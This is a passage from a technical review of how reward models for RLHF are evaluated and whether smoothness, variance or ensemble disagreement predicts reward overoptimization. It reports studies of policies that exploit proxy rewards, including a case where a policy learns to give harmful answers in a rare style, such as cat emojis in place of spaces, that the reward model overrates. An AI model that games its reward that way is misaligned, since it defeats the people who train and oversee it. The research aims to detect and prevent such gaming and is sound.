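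Results also depend on which comparisons go into the accuracy figure. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization directly for 14 public reward models that judge mathematics, using the correctness of the answer as the true reward. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to the proxy and true rewards for n up to 1,024, and defined the degree of overoptimization as

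γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true reward's curve).

A γ of 0 means that the proxy's curve matches the true reward's. The researchers then tried 16 ways of building a test set and checked how well the resulting scores predicted γ. For one policy, the share of the variation in γ that a test explained (r²) ranged from 0.03 to 0.94.

The worst test copied the mathematics part of RewardBench, which pairs correct solutions written by people with wrong ones written by an early version of GPT-4. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and skipped steps, while GPT-4 tended to write at length, so a reward model could often separate them without evaluating the mathematics. The best test used three correct and three incorrect solutions per problem, from a variety of language models, and gave credit only if every correct solution outscored every incorrect one.

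An r² of 0.94 would be very hard for smoothness to beat. But that test is close to a small best-of-n experiment, since both check whether a correct answer gets the top score, and both used the same 500 problems. The correlation was also weaker for reinforcement learning. A test that explained about 90% of the variation in γ explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while a test that tracked γ less closely explained over 83%. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing tests purely to predict γ. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that accuracy need not reflect reliability, and builds its own metric from best-of-n curves.

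It is unclear whether accuracy should be measured on the policy's own responses. Wen and colleagues found that using responses from the model they later optimized lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and raised it only slightly for PPO. The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most useful comparisons were between very good and middling responses, probably because PPO soon produces mostly good ones.

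Calibration might also predict overoptimization. A reward model is well calibrated if people agree with it 80% of the time when it predicts an 80% preference. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review, suggests that neglecting calibration may partly explain why benchmark scores and policy results diverge. But in Wen and colleagues' experiments, calibration error had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the outcome for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

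Many existing benchmarks also overlap. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared five sets of benchmark scores for 17 reward models and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between them. If a smoothness measure correlated this strongly with accuracy, it would add very little information beyond accuracy, even if it predicted overoptimization well.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Unlike accuracy, disagreement between several reward models can be measured without labels, which a developer usually lacks for the strange responses that a policy produces late in training. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random starting weights of the head and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times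 the variance.

Suppose one response gets scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 from five reward models, and another gets 2.5 from every model. The means are 3 and 2.5, so a policy that maximizes the mean chooses the first response, although its lead comes from a single model. Taking the lowest score instead gives 2 and 2.5. The variances are 4 and 0, so subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance from the mean gives 1 and 2.5. The second response ranks higher under both of these methods.

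When PPO maximized the mean, the variance nearly tripled during training. With 25% of the training labels wrong, the variance started higher and grew about 2.5 times, but penalizing it limited the growth to about 20%. So disagreement rose as the policy exploited errors, as a warning signal should. But this evidence, like the correlations between sharpness and reward hacking, comes from changes within training runs.

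The evidence that ensembles work as a training aid is better. When the data contained wrong labels, maximizing the ensemble's mean reward led to overoptimization under best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, but the other two methods did not. Under PPO, those two still needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization completely. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) still describes ensembles as a practical way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

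Ensembles can't detect errors that all their members share. In the earlier example where detail beyond a certain point is padding, five reward models that all score answers by their amount of detail would never disagree, and the policy would still pad its answers.

Smoothing can also hide disagreement. If two reward models give a training response the same score and both have a Lipschitz constant of L, their scores for a response at distance D from it can differ by at most 2LD. At a distance of 0.5, the limit is 1 point for L = 1 and 0.1 points for L = 0.1. Tightly capping the slopes in an ensemble will therefore lower its apparent uncertainty about unfamiliar responses, whether or not its scores become more accurate.

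### Reward variance

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's responses to the same prompt. If all the likely responses get nearly the same score, the policy has almost no reason to prefer one to another. They prove that the time a policy needs to raise its average true reward by a fixed amount is at least

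constant × (average variance)^(−1/3).

Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula because it depends only on the order of the scores. A developer could make learning arbitrarily slow, even with a perfectly accurate reward model, by squeezing its scores together without changing their order.

Razin and colleagues did this in an experiment. ArmoRM, a public reward model, served as the true reward. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters learned from six reward models whose scores were normalized to the same scale. One was the true reward with its differences compressed. The other five were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. The table shows the models trained on the two most extreme mixtures, along with the compressed reward and the true reward.

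| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The negative correlation depends partly on including the compressed reward, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the proxies even produced a higher true reward than training on the true reward.

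These correlations concern early learning, not overoptimization. When training on a proxy continued, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Razin and colleagues also found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. High variance makes a policy learn the proxy reward quickly, even if the proxy is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance with every starting policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but these didn't carry over to the true reward.

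Variance is closely tied to smoothness. For two independent responses y and y′ to the same prompt,

variance = ½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′))².

If r has a Lipschitz constant of L, each difference in score is at most L times the distance between the responses, so

variance ≤ ½ · L² · (average squared distance between two responses).

Suppose the average squared distance is 2. The variance can then be at most 1 when L = 1, and at most 0.01 when L = 0.1. If the variance was at its limit when L = 1, the theorem implies that cutting L to 0.1 raises the minimum training time by a factor of at least 4.6. A low limit on the slope can therefore leave too little variation in reward for a policy to learn quickly.

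If the cap shrinks all score differences equally, a developer can undo the effect by multiplying the scores or raising the learning rate. But responses to the same prompt are usually closer together than responses to different prompts, so the cap may shrink score differences within a prompt the most. Multiplying all the scores by one number can't correct that imbalance.

The inequality doesn't hold in reverse. A reward model can have a huge Lipschitz constant because its reward jumps between responses that the policy never generates, even if its variance is tiny.

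### When slow learning looks like robustness

A slow policy takes longer to reach the point where the true reward falls. If an experiment stops after a fixed number of steps, the policy may seem resistant to overoptimization only because it hasn't reached that point.

The padding example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one developer uses the amount of detail, x, as the proxy reward and another uses x/3. With plain gradient ascent and no KL penalty, the policy's average x rises at a rate proportional to the proxy's slope.

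| Training time | Average true reward with proxy x | Average true reward with proxy x/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1.02 | 0.20 |
| 9 | −7.00 | −1.02 |

Both policies follow the same path at different speeds, so neither proxy is safer when the policies are compared at the same KL divergence. The flatter proxy seems far safer at time 3 only because its policy is at its peak then, while the other has already collapsed.

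A similar problem can affect any comparison between a smoothed reward model and an ordinary one, even when the two differ by more than a change of scale. In Dao and colleagues' design optimization experiments, the optimizers with a smoothness penalty started more slowly and did better later. Delay alone could explain part of that pattern.

### The spread of hidden-state lengths

If h is the reward model's internal representation of a response, also called its hidden state, and w is the vector of the head's weights, the score is

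r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos(angle between w and h).

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* found that ordinary training leaves ‖w‖ close to its starting value of 1, so the growth in the gaps between scores comes from the hidden states. It hypothesizes that too much spread in ‖h‖ is a major cause of over-optimization, which it defines as a reward model improving on familiar data while stagnating or getting worse on new prompts and responses. This is closer to overfitting than to a policy exploiting a proxy, although one can lead to the other.

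Some of the evidence fits the hypothesis. The paper's penalty on the sum of the scores in each training batch narrowed the spread, and the reward models trained with it agreed better with the gold model's rankings of unfamiliar responses. A loss designed to push scores further apart made agreement worse. But a loss that removed the effect of the scores' magnitude did worst, so reducing the influence of length doesn't always help.

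The length of h also varied little. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the plotted lengths range from about 174 to 186. If only the length changed, a score would change by about 7% across that range, so most of the differences between scores must come from the direction of h. The spread in length may therefore be a symptom of overfitting rather than its cause.

The paper tested two reward models by training policies on them. The gold reward stagnated in the second half of training with the ordinary model but kept rising with the penalized one. This supports using the penalty in training, but two reward models are too few to show that the spread of ‖h‖ predicts overoptimization.

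The Lipschitz constant of the head, a measure of its smoothness, is ‖w‖. After ordinary training, it stayed between roughly 0.98 and 1.005 across four base models. Spectral normalization of the head would therefore change almost nothing in these models, and a developer couldn't use the head's constant to choose between them.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) looks at the policy's hidden states instead. In its case study, a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The similarities between the policy's hidden states differed markedly for overoptimized and normal responses. This difference could help detect reward hacking once it has begun, but it doesn't predict which reward model will lead to it.

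### Why a check on the training data isn't enough

Accuracy, disagreement, variance and hidden-state lengths all depend on the responses used to compute them. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that low error on the training distribution often does not guarantee a good policy, no matter how the developer trains the reward model.

One measure of failure is regret, the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy, divided by the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies. A data distribution can be called safe if every reward model with a low average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. Many realistic distributions are unsafe by this definition. The proof takes some bad behaviour that is rare in the data and constructs a reward model that is accurate everywhere else but scores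 the bad behaviour very highly.

Their example is a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests. Someone could write a harmful answer in many styles, for instance with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some will be almost absent from the data. Suppose one style makes up a millionth of the responses and the reward model overrates it by 10 points. This adds only 0.00001 to the average error. But with a KL weight of 0.1, optimization multiplies the style's relative probability by e^100, so the policy uses it almost every time.

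A stronger KL penalty helps in this case. With a weight of 1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the style's share rises only to about 2%. But Fluri and colleagues prove that the problem can remain under RLHF with a KL penalty if the starting policy gives bad responses a low enough probability. A reward model can greatly overrate such responses, because pairs that almost never occur in the training distribution add very little to the Bradley–Terry loss.

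This worst-case result shows that a dangerous reward model with low error exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find it. Fluri and colleagues also prove that any distribution covering every possible behaviour is safe if the error is small enough, but the required error depends on the rarest behaviour and is usually too small to achieve.

Label-free measures computed on the training data, including smoothness, are as vulnerable to this construction as accuracy is. If a developer samples 100,000 responses from the training distribution, there is a 90% chance that none of them uses the rare style. The doctored reward model then gives every sampled response the same score as the true reward, so the variance of its scores and its slopes between sampled responses are also the same.

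A true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant would also cover responses that nobody sampled. If the rare style were 0.5 away from a correctly scored response, overrating it by 10 points would require the two rewards' Lipschitz constants to add up to at least 20, so an upper bound below 20 on their sum would rule out that error. For current transformers, such bounds are either far too large to rule anything out or can be made small only by making the model much less accurate.

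### A fair test of smoothness

A test that could settle whether smoothness predicts overoptimization would need the following steps:

1. Train about 50 reward models of the same size on the same comparisons. Vary the random seed, the regularization and the number of passes through the data, and add a smoothness penalty to only some of them.
2. Put the scores on one scale by dividing each model's scores by their typical standard deviation among the starting policy's responses to a prompt. This also gives every model the same average reward variance.
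3. Measure smoothness on a fixed set of responses before training any policy, using a formula chosen in advance. Include copies of one reward model with rescaled scores or rewritten weights. The formula should give every copy the same value.
4. Optimize the same starting policy against each reward model until well past the peak in true reward, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning with several KL weights.
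5. Compare the true reward at equal KL divergence and again at equal proxy gain.
6. Check whether smoothness predicts the differences among reward models with similar accuracy.

Both comparisons in step 5 are necessary. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence keeps slow learning from being mistaken for robustness. But a policy can drift from its starting point without raising its score much, and so hardly test the reward model. Comparing policies at equal proxy gain ensures that they have exploited their reward models to a similar extent.

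With 50 reward models, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. With 14 models, only a correlation above about 0.53 would be statistically significant.

Researchers have done several of these steps in separate studies. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on one dataset with different amounts of label noise, so the models differed in accuracy. Razin and colleagues put the scores on one scale and measured variance and accuracy before training policies. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also standardizes rewards, so that two reward functions count as equal if they order policies the same way. It then compares full score distributions, because averages can miss differences among the highest scores. Kim and colleagues compared true rewards over the same range of KL divergence, but the 14 public reward models they used differed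 in training data and design.

People can also judge the outcome in place of a gold model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick et al., 2025) compares 12 measures of reward models with human preferences for the resulting policies. According to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, nine reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, a language model learned from each set of picks through DPO, and people cast 12,190 votes on the results. Because the reward models only picked responses, this design tests their rankings but not the sizes of their scores, which reinforcement learning also uses.

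None of these experiments tested smoothness as a predictor. Wu and colleagues showed that training reward models to score paraphrases consistently gives better policies, but they compared training methods rather than many finished reward models.

The best-of-n part of the test is feasible because all 50 reward models can score the same responses from the starting policy. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning would take 450 training runs, with three KL weights and three random seeds for each reward model. But best-of-n alone might miss any advantage of a smoother reward model, which may appear only under stronger optimization. Even 12,500 answers per prompt reach a KL divergence of only 8.4 nats from the starting policy.
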